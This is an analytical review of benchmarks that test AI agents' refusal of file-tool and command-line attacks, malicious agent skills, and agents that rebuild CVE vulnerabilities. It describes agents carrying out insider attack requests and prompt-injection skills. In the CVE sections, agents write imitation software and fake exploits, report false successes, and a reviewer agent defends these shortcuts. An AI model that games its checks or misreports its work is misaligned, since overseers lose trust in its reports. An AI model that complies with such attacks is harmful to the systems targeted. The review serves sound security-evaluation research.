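They also magnify grading errors. If a grader mistook 1% of refusals for compliance, a model that always refused would get a strict rate of only about 90%. The grader was a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, with a second check by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was also one of the models under test.

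With only 115 test requests, chance also affects the results. If a model's true strict rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 115), or about 9 percentage points. At 80% it is about 7 points. Answers to the same request tend to agree, so ten answers per request don't amount to 1,150 independent items. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins imply, because all the models get the same requests.

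The 2025 scores may be based on slightly fewer than 115 requests. A strict rate is a whole number of requests divided by the total, and no whole number out of 115 gives 79.8%, 73.4% or 19.3%, all strict rates in the paper. All three are possible with 109 requests, as 87, 80 and 21 out of 109. Leaving out six requests would make little difference to the conclusions, but anyone trying to reproduce the scores would need to know which six.

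### Preference training and retrieved examples

Halloran compares two main ways of using the examples. The first is to train the model on them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a model so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one. For a request x with preferred answer y⁺ and dispreferred answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

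Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the refusal, lowers that of the attack, or both. A variant called SafeDPO also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

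The second method, which Halloran calls RAG-Pref, leaves the model unchanged. It stores the preferred and dispreferred answers in two searchable collections. When a request arrives, the system finds the two closest entries in each collection, adds them to the model's instructions, and tells the model to follow the preferred examples and avoid the dispreferred ones. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up text and giving it to a model before it answers.

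This approach suits a catalogue that grows every day, because a builder can add new examples without retraining. It is also quick to set up. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, preparing the collections took about six seconds, while DPO took 13.3 hours. But the longer instructions slow the model down, so the test run took 1.8 hours instead of 1.4.

Halloran also proves that adding dispreferred examples to preferred ones never increases the expected uncertainty about the model's answer. The proof splits the information that the examples carry about the answer Y to a request X into two parts:

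I(Y; Z⁺, Z⁻ | X) = I(Y; Z⁺ | X) + I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺)

Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the retrieved preferred and dispreferred examples. The last term cannot be negative, but this would be true for any extra text. A non-negative term also doesn't show that the answers become safer, because a model can become more certain to comply rather than refuse.

The experiments are better evidence that the dispreferred examples help. When Halloran retrieved only preferred examples, two of the models refused less often than with no examples. With both kinds, every model refused more often.

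### What the models refused

The 2026 results cover five open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that power most commercial agents today. The figures are mean refusal rates, in per cent.

| Model | As released | DPO | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref | SafeDPO and RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | 63 | 75 |
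| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 28 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 64 | 64 |

No model refused more than 35% of the time as released, and none exceeded 47% after preference training. The two DeepSeek models hardly changed. The one-point drop under SafeDPO is too small to be meaningful on a test set of this size.

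RAG-Pref did much better on four of the five models. It reached 95% on Llama-3.1-8B, but its other results ranged from 28% to 64%. OPAD, a rival method that adjusts word probabilities as the model writes, reached 59% on Llama-3.2-1B, where RAG-Pref reached only 28%. RAG-Pref beat OPAD on the other three released models that could run both.

Training on a thousand refusals achieved surprisingly little, and more training doesn't seem to help. Halloran trained the larger DeepSeek model for 90 passes through the data instead of 15, but the loss had levelled off early. Ten versions of the DPO loss did not improve on the standard one on Llama-3.2-1B.

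The design of the examples may partly explain this. After DPO, a small Llama model answered the Ambari request by saying it would be happy to help and asking about the directory structure, neither refusing nor making a series of tool calls. DPO compares only the two answers stored in each example, so a model can learn to rank a refusal above an attack and still produce a third kind of answer that training never discouraged.

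Reporting mean refusal also makes the 2026 results look stronger than they would under the measure the 2025 paper recommended. The 2025 paper warned that mean and majority rates greatly overstate security, but its successor's main results are means. The 2025 paper gives strict rates for some of the same models and methods.

| Model and method | Mean (2026) | Strict (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B as released | 35% | 23.8% |
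| Llama-3.1-8B with RAG-Pref | 95% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and RAG-Pref | 97% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with RAG-Pref | 64% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DPO and RAG-Pref | 68% | 24.8% |

The 2025 paper's means for the third and fourth rows match the 2026 figures, so the comparison is probably fair. RAG-Pref still helps a lot by the strict measure, but even in the best case for RAG-Pref alone, about a quarter of the harmful requests got at least one compliant answer in ten attempts.

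The averages in the 2025 paper need more caution. The paper reports that the average strict refusal rate fell from 8.5% before preference training to 6.7% after it, but also that training improved strict refusal by 87% on average. All three figures could in principle be correct, because an average of percentage improvements gives a lot of weight to models that start near zero. A model that goes from 1% to 4% counts as a 300% improvement, which could outweigh losses in other models.

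The 6.7% can't be the average refusal rate after DPO across all eight models tested. The paper reports 34% for one model and 23.9% for another, Llama-3.2-1B, so the average would be 7.2% even if the other six had never refused anything. The 6.7% would make more sense as a gain in percentage points, which would take the average from 8.5% to 15.2%, but that is a guess. The rates for individual models are more reliable.

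### Whether the models still help

In the 2025 paper, the models accepted nearly all of 171 harmless requests under every method. But the researchers had chosen their grader partly because it classed the answers to those same requests as acceptances. They rejected other graders as inaccurate for marking some of these answers as refusals. They may have been right, but the choice made a near-perfect score likely, so the result is weak evidence that the defences don't make models refuse harmless requests.

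The 2026 paper has no set of harmless test requests for file tools. Halloran measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two general tests of how well a model answers questions and holds a conversation. RAG-Pref improved the scores on both, but for those tests it retrieved examples from a general collection of good and bad answers, not from the collection of attacks and refusals. The results therefore don't show how often an agent with the attack examples in its instructions would refuse an administrator's request to search the Ambari logs for the cause of a crash.

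## Turning ATT&CK techniques, weakness classes and malicious code into agent tests

Unlike a CVE record, an ATT&CK technique or a CWE class doesn't give a test builder a specific case to reproduce, so the builder has to invent one. To test whether an agent will steal passwords from unprotected files, for example, the builder has to decide which machine holds the files, what access the agent starts with, how to word the request and what counts as theft. Two builders could make all of these choices differently and both say they had tested the same technique.

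This limits how far a reader can check translation fidelity. They can compare a task built from a CVE record with the flaw in the record, but for a task built from a technique, they can only judge whether the invented case is a fair example.

Malicious code is already specific, but it was usually written for a different setting. A harmful Python package, for example, typically runs when a developer installs or loads it. To use it in an agent test, a builder has to move the same behaviour to a place where an agent would encounter it.

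### How three experts translated ATT&CK

AdvCLI is a misuse test for agents that work through a computer's command line. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, built it from ATT&CK's Enterprise catalogue, which covers attacks on company systems. (The project is separate from CVE-Factory, whose first two authors are also called Luo and Zhang.)

They used MITRE's data on which operating systems each technique applies to and kept the ones for Linux. They then reviewed these one at a time and dropped any they couldn't safely reproduce and check on isolated machines, which left 77 techniques under 10 tactics.

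They made 140 tasks from these. Forty are direct requests, which state a harmful goal. Another 74 also tell the agent which technique to use. The other 26 are multi-stage tasks, in which the agent has to use several techniques in order, as an intruder would in a full attack.

Three researchers with about three years' experience in agent testing and safety wrote and checked the tasks. For each candidate task, they separately recorded the tactic and technique, the target machine, the agent's starting access, the expected effect and how a program could check for it. They kept a task only if all three agreed that it matched the technique, was feasible and had a correct check. The task also had to work the same way after every reset, and it had to change something on a machine, so requests for harmful text alone didn't qualify.

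The test environment has three Linux machines on a private network, which stand in for an employee's workstation, an administration server and a web server. The agent runs on the workstation. All the data and passwords are fake. The imagined attacker is an insider who has an account but can act only by giving the agent instructions in ordinary language.

The verifiers apply fixed rules and never use a language model as a judge. Some check from a separate session for the expected effect, such as a missing file. Others check the agent's own session for things visible only there, such as temporary files. Some tasks require the agent to leave behind something that acts later, so the test first creates the conditions that would trigger it.

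### Starting to act and achieving the outcome

Luo and colleagues report two measures. An agent has started to act if it makes at least one tool call that interacts with the machine after receiving the request. It has achieved the outcome only if the verifier confirms the harmful effect. The averages below cover 14 pairings of an agent program with a model. The last column is the second average divided by the first.

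| Kind of task | Tasks | Started to act | Achieved the outcome | Achieved, as a share of started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 40 | 44.46% | 24.46% | 55% |
| Technique-based | 74 | 71.53% | 46.14% | 65% |
| Multi-stage | 26 | 40.11% | 18.68% | 47% |

The seven agent programs were ReAct (a basic research design), OpenClaw, OpenAI's Agent SDK, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and two versions of Cursor. The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

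The paper's overall success rate of 29.76% weights the three kinds of task equally, although there are almost three times as many technique-based tasks as multi-stage ones. If every task counted equally, the rate would be about 35%.

The starting measure counts any agent that makes a single exploratory call, even one that looks at a file, realises what the user wants and then refuses. Starting therefore doesn't imply compliance, and the gap between the two measures contains late refusals as well as failed attempts. An agent that asks a clarifying question counts as not having started, although it hasn't refused.

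The table suggests that agents scored low on multi-stage tasks more because they often didn't start them than because they failed to finish them. Agents started technique-based tasks 1.8 times as often as multi-stage ones, and were 1.4 times as likely to finish those they started. Luo and colleagues attribute the low multi-stage score to the difficulty of planning and completing several steps, which explains part of it. A developer who read 18.68% purely as a limit on ability would underestimate what the same agents could do if they refused less often.

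The scores also depend on which agent framework runs the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed one of the 26 multi-stage tasks with ReAct and 15 with OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the outcome in 62% of technique-based tasks in Cursor's command-line version and 39% in its editor.

All these figures come from single attempts. When Luo and colleagues ran each task five times in eight of the pairings and counted a success if any attempt worked, the average success rate for technique-based tasks rose from 46% to 70%. As with the strict refusal rate for MCP-FBAs, a single attempt understates what a persistent user could get.

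### Using language models to multiply cases

A CWE class involves no attacker with a goal, so it suits tests of whether a model writes, finds or fixes flawed code. Such tests usually contain nothing for the model to refuse. *SeCodePLT* (2024) built a benchmark of this kind by taking the 50 top-ranked CWE classes, keeping those with CVE records from the previous five years and merging similar ones, which left 44.

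For Python, experts wrote 153 "seed" cases by hand. Each has a task description, a vulnerable and a fixed version of the code, and tests for whether the code works and whether it is safe. One seed, based on an earlier flaw in sqlparse (CVE-2023-30608), asks the model for a short function that separates the text inside a pair of parentheses from the text outside. A careless search pattern does this correctly on normal input but takes extremely long on certain hostile input. The task description doesn't mention this danger, although testers can add a reminder. The seed keeps the same type of mistake but doesn't require the model to work with sqlparse itself.

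GPT-4o then reworded the descriptions, and a second step renamed variables and functions. Each seed yielded up to ten samples. The builders ran both versions of the code in every sample and kept the sample only if both versions worked and only the fixed one passed the safety tests. They also rejected samples too similar to their seeds.

The full benchmark has about 1,600 human-checked cases and more than 5,900 samples in all, but rewording increases the number of samples more than their variety. *aiXamine* (2025), which used an earlier version, counts 1,345 Python samples across 27 CWE classes. If these came from the same 153 seeds, people wrote fewer than six scenarios per class on average.

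Hand-written cases may also be easier than real ones. The C and C++ cases come from ARVO, the collection of real memory errors, and their builders describe them as more complex than the Python seeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, fixed 64% of the Python cases on the first attempt and 16% of the C and C++ cases. Some of that gap may come from the difference in languages.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for more of the work. It is designed to test scanners that look for malicious "skills". A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job, and anyone can publish one. The benchmark starts from 3,026 malicious packages from PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 20,961 texts designed to manipulate language models.

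A language model labelled each item by its harmful behaviour and had to cite evidence for the label. The researchers classify attacks by where they are (the skill's code, its instructions or both), which of 15 behaviours they involve, and how the attacker hides them. This gives 108 valid combinations. A language model then wrote new skills for each combination, using the labelled items as examples.

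An agent ran each candidate skill in an isolated container, and monitoring software recorded file, process and network activity. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code, 91.9% for mixed attacks and 75.8% for attacks in instructions.

These pass rates measure different things for attacks in code and attacks in instructions. An attack in code normally passes because a fixed rule matches a recorded event to an expected one. A single match is enough, so a skill meant to steal a file could pass by opening it without sending it anywhere. For an attack in instructions, a language model can also judge the agent's output, and the skill passes if the agent either obeyed the attack or recognised and refused it. The share of instruction attacks that worked is therefore probably lower than 75.8%.

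The rule makes sense for testing scanners, because a skill is still malicious even if an agent refuses to follow it. But anyone reusing these skills to measure compliance would need to know which ones the agent had obeyed.

### What agreement among experts buys

The three projects differ most in how much of the work people did or checked.

| | AdvCLI | SeCodePLT | MalSkillBench, generated skills |
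|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 140 | More than 5,900 | 3,214 |
| Who or what wrote them | Three experts | Experts and existing collections, then a language model | A language model |
| Cases that people checked individually | 140 | About 1,600 | 300 |

The main benefit of AdvCLI's approach is that an agent's failures are easier to interpret. The experts reproduced each task on the test machines before including it, so a task that an agent fails is unlikely to be impossible. MCP-FBAs lacks this assurance because nobody ran its tool calls. AdvCLI's experts also agreed on a checkable outcome in advance, so an agent cannot pass just by describing an attack convincingly.

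Automated methods can also have good evidence behind them. Two researchers reviewed 300 of MalSkillBench's generated skills and accepted every label. If the sample was random, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. But the reviewers were checking existing labels with the system's evidence in front of them, and people tend to accept plausible answers they might not have reached themselves. AdvCLI's experts, by contrast, made their first judgements separately.

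Three colleagues agreeing on ATT&CK labels doesn't show that outsiders would choose the same ones. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared how security companies label their detection rules for 37 threats, such as particular malware and attackers. The companies often gave the same threat different ATT&CK labels, which the researchers considered equally valid. Another team of experts could therefore reproduce every AdvCLI task and still count a different number of techniques.

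This care keeps the test small. Each of the 26 multi-stage tasks counts for almost four percentage points, and four of the 14 pairings completed exactly one. A pairing that scores about 46% on the 74 technique-based tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that manual work limits the benchmark's size and suggest automating some of that work.

Manual work also lags behind changes in the catalogue. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). Defense Evasion is the most common tactic in AdvCLI, so someone would have to relabel a large part of the benchmark to match the current catalogue.

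The experts' choices also affect the scores. Some tasks may depend on settings that the researchers deliberately weakened, which makes success more likely. Because a program must be able to check the outcome, the tasks favour visible changes to a machine over, say, deceiving an employee. An invented case may not be as hard as a real one, even if it uses a method that ATT&CK lists because real intruders have used it. A 46% success rate on these tasks and machines therefore doesn't estimate how often an insider would succeed at a real company.

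### What "covers 77 techniques" means

The share of ATT&CK that AdvCLI covers depends on what one counts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for October list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of them, in the Enterprise catalogue. AdvCLI's 77 entries, some of which are sub-techniques, equal about a third of the number of techniques, or 11% of techniques and sub-techniques together. Neither figure is a fair score for AdvCLI, because many of the other ATT&CK entries concern Windows, cloud services or activity outside the victim's network.

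Depth is a bigger problem, because AdvCLI covers 77 techniques with only 74 technique-based tasks. Many tasks combine several techniques, so some techniques appear repeatedly, while others may appear only once or as one step in a longer attack.

Some tactics appear to be covered by very few tasks. For Initial Access and Lateral Movement, every published score is either 0% or 100%, which suggests a single task for each. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of eight pairings to score 100% on Initial Access, yet its success rate on technique-based tasks was the lowest of the eight. Luo and colleagues rightly advise caution about these two tactics. Even Credential Access, which they call the most exposed tactic, seems to have only 11 tasks.

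One test task also covers only one way of carrying out a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each distinct way an implementation and proposes measuring security software by how many it detects. On Windows, for example, an attacker can schedule a task through a scripting language, a command-line tool or the system's settings database. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8. The same measure would suit agent tests, since an agent might refuse one implementation and carry out another. The number of known implementations would be provisional, because Feffer's team used a language model to extract them from ATT&CK and a public library of security tests, and attackers may know others.

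Labeling a test with a technique doesn't guarantee that the agent used it. AdvCLI's verifiers check the effect on the machine. Unless a check also covers the method, an agent could reach the same result another way and the technique would still count as tested.

Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) wrote the 81 tasks in *CritBench*, which tests agents on the control systems of electrical substations, before matching them to eight techniques in ATT&CK's catalogue for industrial systems. *CritBench* averages about ten tasks per technique, far more than AdvCLI, but covers far fewer techniques. Labelling the tasks afterwards led to some loose matches. For example, tasks that require an agent to audit configuration files come under "Project File Infection", a technique for tampering with such files.

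Even when a test set covers every category, its builders must still decide how much each should count. Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills published by real attackers. Of these, 81% came from two accounts, and 86.6% delivered malware. VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus scanners, caught 87.9% of these skills but only 21.6% of the whole malicious set, in which the generated skills spread across all 108 combinations. The 87.9% figure is more relevant to a company worried about those campaigns. The 21.6% figure shows that the service would miss many other kinds of attack, but its exact value depends on how many skills the researchers generated for each combination.

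AdvCLI covers 77 techniques, meaning that three experts included each one in at least one task that they could run and check. A low score doesn't show that an agent is safe against all 77. To support a claim about any one technique, a benchmark would need to report how many tasks use it, how many implementations those tasks include and how the agent did on each.

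## Rebuilding CVE records as executable tasks

A CVE record, unlike an ATT&CK technique, describes one flaw in particular software, so someone building a task from it can install that software, attack it and see whether the flaw is there. This is the strongest available test of whether the task matches the record, because a task that only resembles the record's description will fail it. For years only people could do this work, and it was slow. Since 2025, agents have done it for a few dollars a record, but many of their reported successes are false.

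### Why a single crash isn't enough

A run is most convincing when it includes a comparison. If an input causes a recursion error in sqlparse 0.4.4 but not in version 0.5.0, which contains the fix, and an ordinary query does not cause the error in 0.4.4, then the flaw in CVE-2024-4340 is almost certainly the cause. A crash alone is much weaker evidence, because a badly written script can crash any version.

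*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) audited 102 vulnerabilities that another team had rebuilt with language models. Chen took 30 cases that had shown a sign of success and repeated the attack on a version that was supposed to contain the fix. The sign appeared again in 20. One script crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by passing an empty value to one of its functions, which would crash any version. Ordinary input also produced the sign in seven of the 16 cases where that test was conclusive. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different CVE from the one it was supposed to reproduce.

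The figure of 20 may be somewhat high. Some of the supposedly fixed versions came from discontinued Linux releases whose package archives don't contain the fix, so the attack should still have worked on them. All 102 cases come from one project, and other projects may do better.

The sqlparse flaw is one of the 102. It passed both comparisons, but Chen didn't count it as confirmed because the sign of success didn't match the outcome Chen had written down in advance from the NVD's description. Only two cases met all three conditions, although Chen hadn't run every comparison on every case.

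### What rebuilding cost by hand

The best record of the manual work dates from 2018. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, describe how five experienced analysts spent 3,600 hours on 368 memory errors in Linux software, or almost ten hours each. (The CVE-GENIE paper attributes this work to 43 people, but those were security professionals who answered a separate survey.)

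The analysts first used only the public reports and sensible defaults, such as a Linux release from the year of the report. This way, they reproduced 54.9% of the flaws. They then debugged the failures by hand and guessed at missing details, which raised the figure to 95.9%.

Even when combined, the available reports for 95.1% of the vulnerabilities lacked at least one detail that full instructions would include. Most reports didn't explain how to install the software, but the defaults often made up for this. For 26.4% of the vulnerabilities, the reports didn't explain how to trigger the flaw, which was much harder to work around.

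The jump from 54.9% to 95.9% suggests that when an agent fails to rebuild a vulnerability, it most likely lacked information or time, so the failure is weak evidence that the record is wrong.

### How CVE-GENIE and CVE-Factory divide the work

CVE-GENIE and CVE-Factory both give each part of the job to a separate agent. A single agent given the whole job rebuilt none of 15 easy vulnerabilities in CVE-GENIE's tests and none of 31 in CVE-Factory's, though both results come from 2025 models.

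| Job | CVE-GENIE | CVE-Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | A program downloads the source code, fix and advisories, and an agent summarises them | An agent searches the web and writes notes for each later agent |
| Build the environment | One agent reads the code and plans, and another installs the software | One agent builds it without seeing the tests or the fix |
| Produce a check | One agent writes an exploit, and another writes a verifier for it | One agent writes the instruction, the tests and a reference fix before the environment exists |
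| Criticise the result | Separate critics review the environment, the exploit and the verifier | Fixed scripts test each stage, two agents repair what fails, and a third reviews the whole task |

CVE-GENIE's verifier is a script that runs the exploit and prints a secret word if the exploit worked. Checking for a crash is simple, but other flaws need more preparation. CVE-2024-5129, in a web service called Lunary, let anyone delete other people's datasets. The verifier for this flaw adds a dataset to Lunary's database, runs the exploit and checks whether the dataset is gone. Earlier versions used a mock web server, and the critic rejected them.

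CVE-Factory checks that each task's vulnerability test fails before the fix is applied and passes afterward. Every task therefore includes a comparison like Chen's, although an agent wrote the fix, which may differ from the official one.

CVE-GENIE does not repeat the attack on fixed software. Its revised sqlparse verifier stops immediately if the installed version is 0.5.0 or later, so running it on the fixed version would only confirm the version number.

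The critics make a large difference. When Ullah and colleagues removed the critic that reviews verifiers, CVE-GENIE correctly rebuilt only eight of the 15 easy cases. They report that false reproductions rose by 47%. Seven is 47% of 15, so the other seven cases were probably all false successes. When they removed every opportunity to revise the work, CVE-GENIE rebuilt only five cases correctly.

### What CVE-GENIE rebuilt

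In the large-scale test, Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE on 841 records published between June 2024 and May 2025, all for software with public source code. Each record got up to three attempts, with a limit of $5 and 45 minutes. CVE-GENIE reported success on 428 records, or 51%, at an average of $2.77 per record. If that average includes failures, each success cost about $5.44, far less than ten hours of an expert's time.

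| Type of software | Rebuilt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 163 of 224 | 73% |
| AI and machine-learning platforms | 22 of 38 | 58% |
| Web applications | 171 of 383 | 45% |
| Desktop applications | 6 of 34 | 18% |
| Blockchain and financial software | 1 of 13 | 8% |

An agent can often install a library with one command, while a web application may need a database, accounts and several settings. Libraries will therefore make up a larger share of a dataset made from CVE-GENIE's successes than of the records it started from. Agents also need access to installation instructions. CVE-GENIE built none of the vulnerable versions of Discourse, a program for running online forums, because the project's installation guide is on an outside website that the agents couldn't open.

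The researchers withheld parts of the record for the 15 easy cases, and the agents' failures show what each part contributes. The fix shows where the mistake is in the code, and without it agents searched unrelated files until they ran out of money. Without the advisory, agents mostly failed at setting up the software and checking the result, since advisories often mention the versions and settings that an attack needs.

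The large-scale test gives conflicting evidence on whether a proof of concept helps. In the 25 most common weakness classes, CVE-GENIE rebuilt 56% of the cases that had a proof of concept and 43% of those that didn't. But the paper also reports that 231 of the 428 successes had none. Since about 49% of all records lacked one, this would mean that CVE-GENIE did better without a proof of concept. The breakdown by class is more plausible, and 231 may be the number of successes that had a proof of concept.

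### Imitations, wrong versions and assumed success

While developing CVE-GENIE, Ullah and colleagues repeatedly saw three mistakes in the agents that set up software. When the real program wouldn't install, the agents wrote a simplified imitation and used that. They installed the newest version of a package when the task needed an old, vulnerable one. They also started servers without checking that the servers were running. The agents that wrote exploits sometimes produced fake ones.

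The researchers told the critics to look for these mistakes. Agents usually corrected small faults, such as a missing check, after one round of criticism. Imitations persisted even after five rounds, so the final system allows one round at the setup stage and then gives up.

In trials, the critics were more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work, which should keep false successes down. But the researchers don't report how many of the 428 successes were false, even among the 50 they examined by hand to explain the results.

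Newer models still build and attack simulations when the real flaw is hard to reproduce. *ReproBench* (He, Wu et al., 2026) gave five models from 2026 only a CVE identifier and asked them to reproduce flaws in the firmware of routers, cameras and similar devices. Each model tried each of 30 vulnerabilities three times. In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent attacked a simulation it had written itself. The models triggered the real flaw in only eight of the 150 model-vulnerability pairs.

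Device software is among the hardest to rebuild because it needs particular hardware, which a builder has to emulate on an ordinary computer. But builders sometimes write an imitation for reasons other than difficulty. For one Xiaomi router flaw, the builder assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the software was unavailable and wrote a fake server. In the other run, the builder checked Xiaomi's download site and found the software there.

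A language model scored the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The scoring rules gave no credit for triggering a flaw in anything but the real program. Without that rule, many of the simulations would have looked like successes, because they often came with valid crash messages and convincing reports.

### Counting CVE-Factory's successes

Luo and colleagues reviewed every success that CVE-Factory reported, so their results better show how far to trust such reports. Reviewers required the real vulnerable source code, a test that runs the attack, and a fix that repairs the faulty code rather than upgrading to a safe version.

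| | Records | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 554 | 100% |
| Reported as successful | 499 | 90% |
| Rejected by reviewers | 187 | 34% |
| Accepted by reviewers | 312 | 56% |

The reviewers therefore accepted 63% of the reported successes. (The paper's introduction puts the number of attempts at 454, but the 499 successes and 55 failures add up to 554.)

The CVE-Factory paper reports a headline success rate of 66.2%, excluding cases it calls objectively irreproducible. The rate matches 312 out of 471, so it appears to exclude 83 records. For 42 of these, the source code was deleted, behind a paywall or otherwise unavailable. Another six failed for outside reasons, such as network timeouts. In the remaining 35, CVE-Factory's own scripts couldn't read the test results.

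Those 35 are failures of the system and belong in the denominator, which lowers the rate to 61.7%. Leaving out the 42 is fair when measuring how well CVE-Factory rebuilds software it can obtain. But it reported all 42 as successes, and these are among its worst errors for someone deciding whether to trust its reports.

The reviewers rejected tasks for these reasons:

| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
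| Imitation software, with the real source out of reach | 42 |
| Imitation software, although the real source was available | 52 |
| A test that searches the source code and never runs the attack | 51 |
| An environment that gives away the fix | 24 |
| An invalid reference fix | 8 |
| A test that bypasses the part of the program that users see | 5 |
| An invalid test | 5 |

The phrase "verified by execution" can be misleading for the 51 tasks with a test that only searches the code. CVE-Factory ran those tests and got the right results before and after the fix, but searching a file for a line of text doesn't show that anyone can exploit the flaw.

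### How excuses got past the reviewer

CVE-Factory's instructions forbid imitations of the original program and tests that only search the code, and its last agent is assigned to remove them. Luo and colleagues traced most of the remaining cases to early decisions. In one, the first agent noted that the source program was too complex and chose to imitate it. Later agents worked from such notes, and the final reviewer sometimes defended the shortcuts, for instance by arguing that building the whole project would be very complex.

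The researchers also tried using a separate language model to judge finished tasks. Its first version accepted false successes in 16 of 70 cases, mainly because it relied on the earlier agents' justifications. They then gave it ten categories of fault to look for, worked examples, and an instruction to ignore those justifications. The revised judge agreed with human reviewers on all 500 vulnerabilities in a second test.

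This is encouraging, because human review is the slowest part of the process. But the team already had 499 reviewed successes, and if the 500 test cases overlap with the ones that guided the judge's revision, the judge may do less well on new tasks. The revision was also based on known kinds of shortcut, and a future agent may find others. The count of 312 does not depend on the judge, because people made those decisions.

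### What agreement with experts leaves out

Luo and colleagues used PatchEval, the set that experts rebuilt by hand, for a different kind of check. CVE-Factory rebuilt 215 of PatchEval's 230 vulnerabilities from the same starting information. The other 15 wouldn't run on the team's hardware. The team then swapped parts between the two sets.

| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| CVE-Factory's fixes, in the experts' environments with the experts' tests | 95.35% passed |
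| The experts' fixes, in CVE-Factory's environments with its tests | 96.13% passed, after exclusions |
| CVE-Factory's tests, in the experts' unfixed environments | 54.88% passed |
| CVE-Factory's tests, compared with the experts' by an AI agent | 73.91% equal or better |

The 95% figure shows that CVE-Factory writes good fixes, but it is only indirect evidence that its tasks are good, because an agent could write a correct fix and still build a poor environment.

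The 96% figure is more relevant to fidelity, but it excludes cases where the researchers judged CVE-Factory's tests to be stricter than the experts'. In one case, the experts' version of a fix protects a text-handling library on Unix but not on Windows, and CVE-Factory tests both. Requiring protection on Windows may be correct, but the stricter test would fail an agent that wrote exactly the fix the library's maintainers released.

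The third result is that CVE-Factory's tests worked in only 54.88% of the experts' environments. The paper says that 16.03% of the failures came from stricter security standards and 29.09% from testing the whole system where the experts tested one part. But those two figures and the 54.88% add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably percentages of all the tasks, not just of the failures. If so, the researchers attributed every failure to their tests being more demanding and none to a mistake. Strictness is also an odd explanation, because a stricter test might reject an expert's fix, but it should still find a flaw in software that nobody has fixed.

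PatchEval is also an easier source than the CVE list. Experts had already rebuilt everything in it, and every task runs in a single container (an isolated package of a program and what it needs). The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence about records taken straight from the CVE list, where only 56% of attempts passed review.

CVE-Factory's speed is less open to doubt. It averaged 48 minutes per vulnerability, compared with the five to 24 hours that experts report. On a random sample of 31 vulnerabilities, its success rate was 90.3%, compared with 48.4% for CVE-GENIE. If the 90.3% counts successes as CVE-Factory reported them, human reviewers might have rejected many of them.

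### How LiveCVEBench came out of this work

LiveCVEBench consists of rebuilt vulnerabilities that passed human review. Its 190 repair tasks come from 153 code repositories. Luo and colleagues plan to keep adding tasks as new CVE records appear, partly to compare models on flaws from before and after each model's release.

The tasks are more complicated than PatchEval's in that 53 of them require the agent to deal with at least two containers, such as a website and its database. The tests also interact with the running system as a user would, whereas the experts' tests often call a single function.

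The paper says that agents must work out the cause of a flaw from the ambiguous symptoms in a user's report, but its full example is easier. The supposed user of a WordPress plugin describes the suspicious behaviour, names the file and function that contain the mistake, explains what is wrong with the code and suggests how to restrict the input. An agent that repairs this plugin has shown that it can follow a good diagnosis, but finding the flaw would be harder. To know what a LiveCVEBench score measures, readers would need to check how many of the instructions are this helpful.

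Even so, the best combination of a 2025 model and an agent program, Claude Opus 4.5 with Terminus-2, repaired only 42% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. The same model repaired 28% with Claude Code, and the researchers attribute the lower rate to instructions that didn't require it to test its fixes.

### NICE and checks that a reader can inspect

A rebuilt vulnerability is useful as evidence only while it runs. Old packages disappear from download sites, and the systems they run on change. Chen tried the published software from 18 research projects on AI and vulnerabilities. Only ten completed their main workflow as released, and one more worked after small repairs.

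*NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain et al., 2026) stores each vulnerability as a recipe, a text file that lists the exact software and settings for one or more virtual machines, the steps of the attack and the conditions that should hold afterwards. It builds the machines from the recipe with Nix, a package system that can retrieve old versions of software, then runs the attack and checks the conditions. An earlier study found that 99.5% of Nix packages could still be rebuilt after more than five years.

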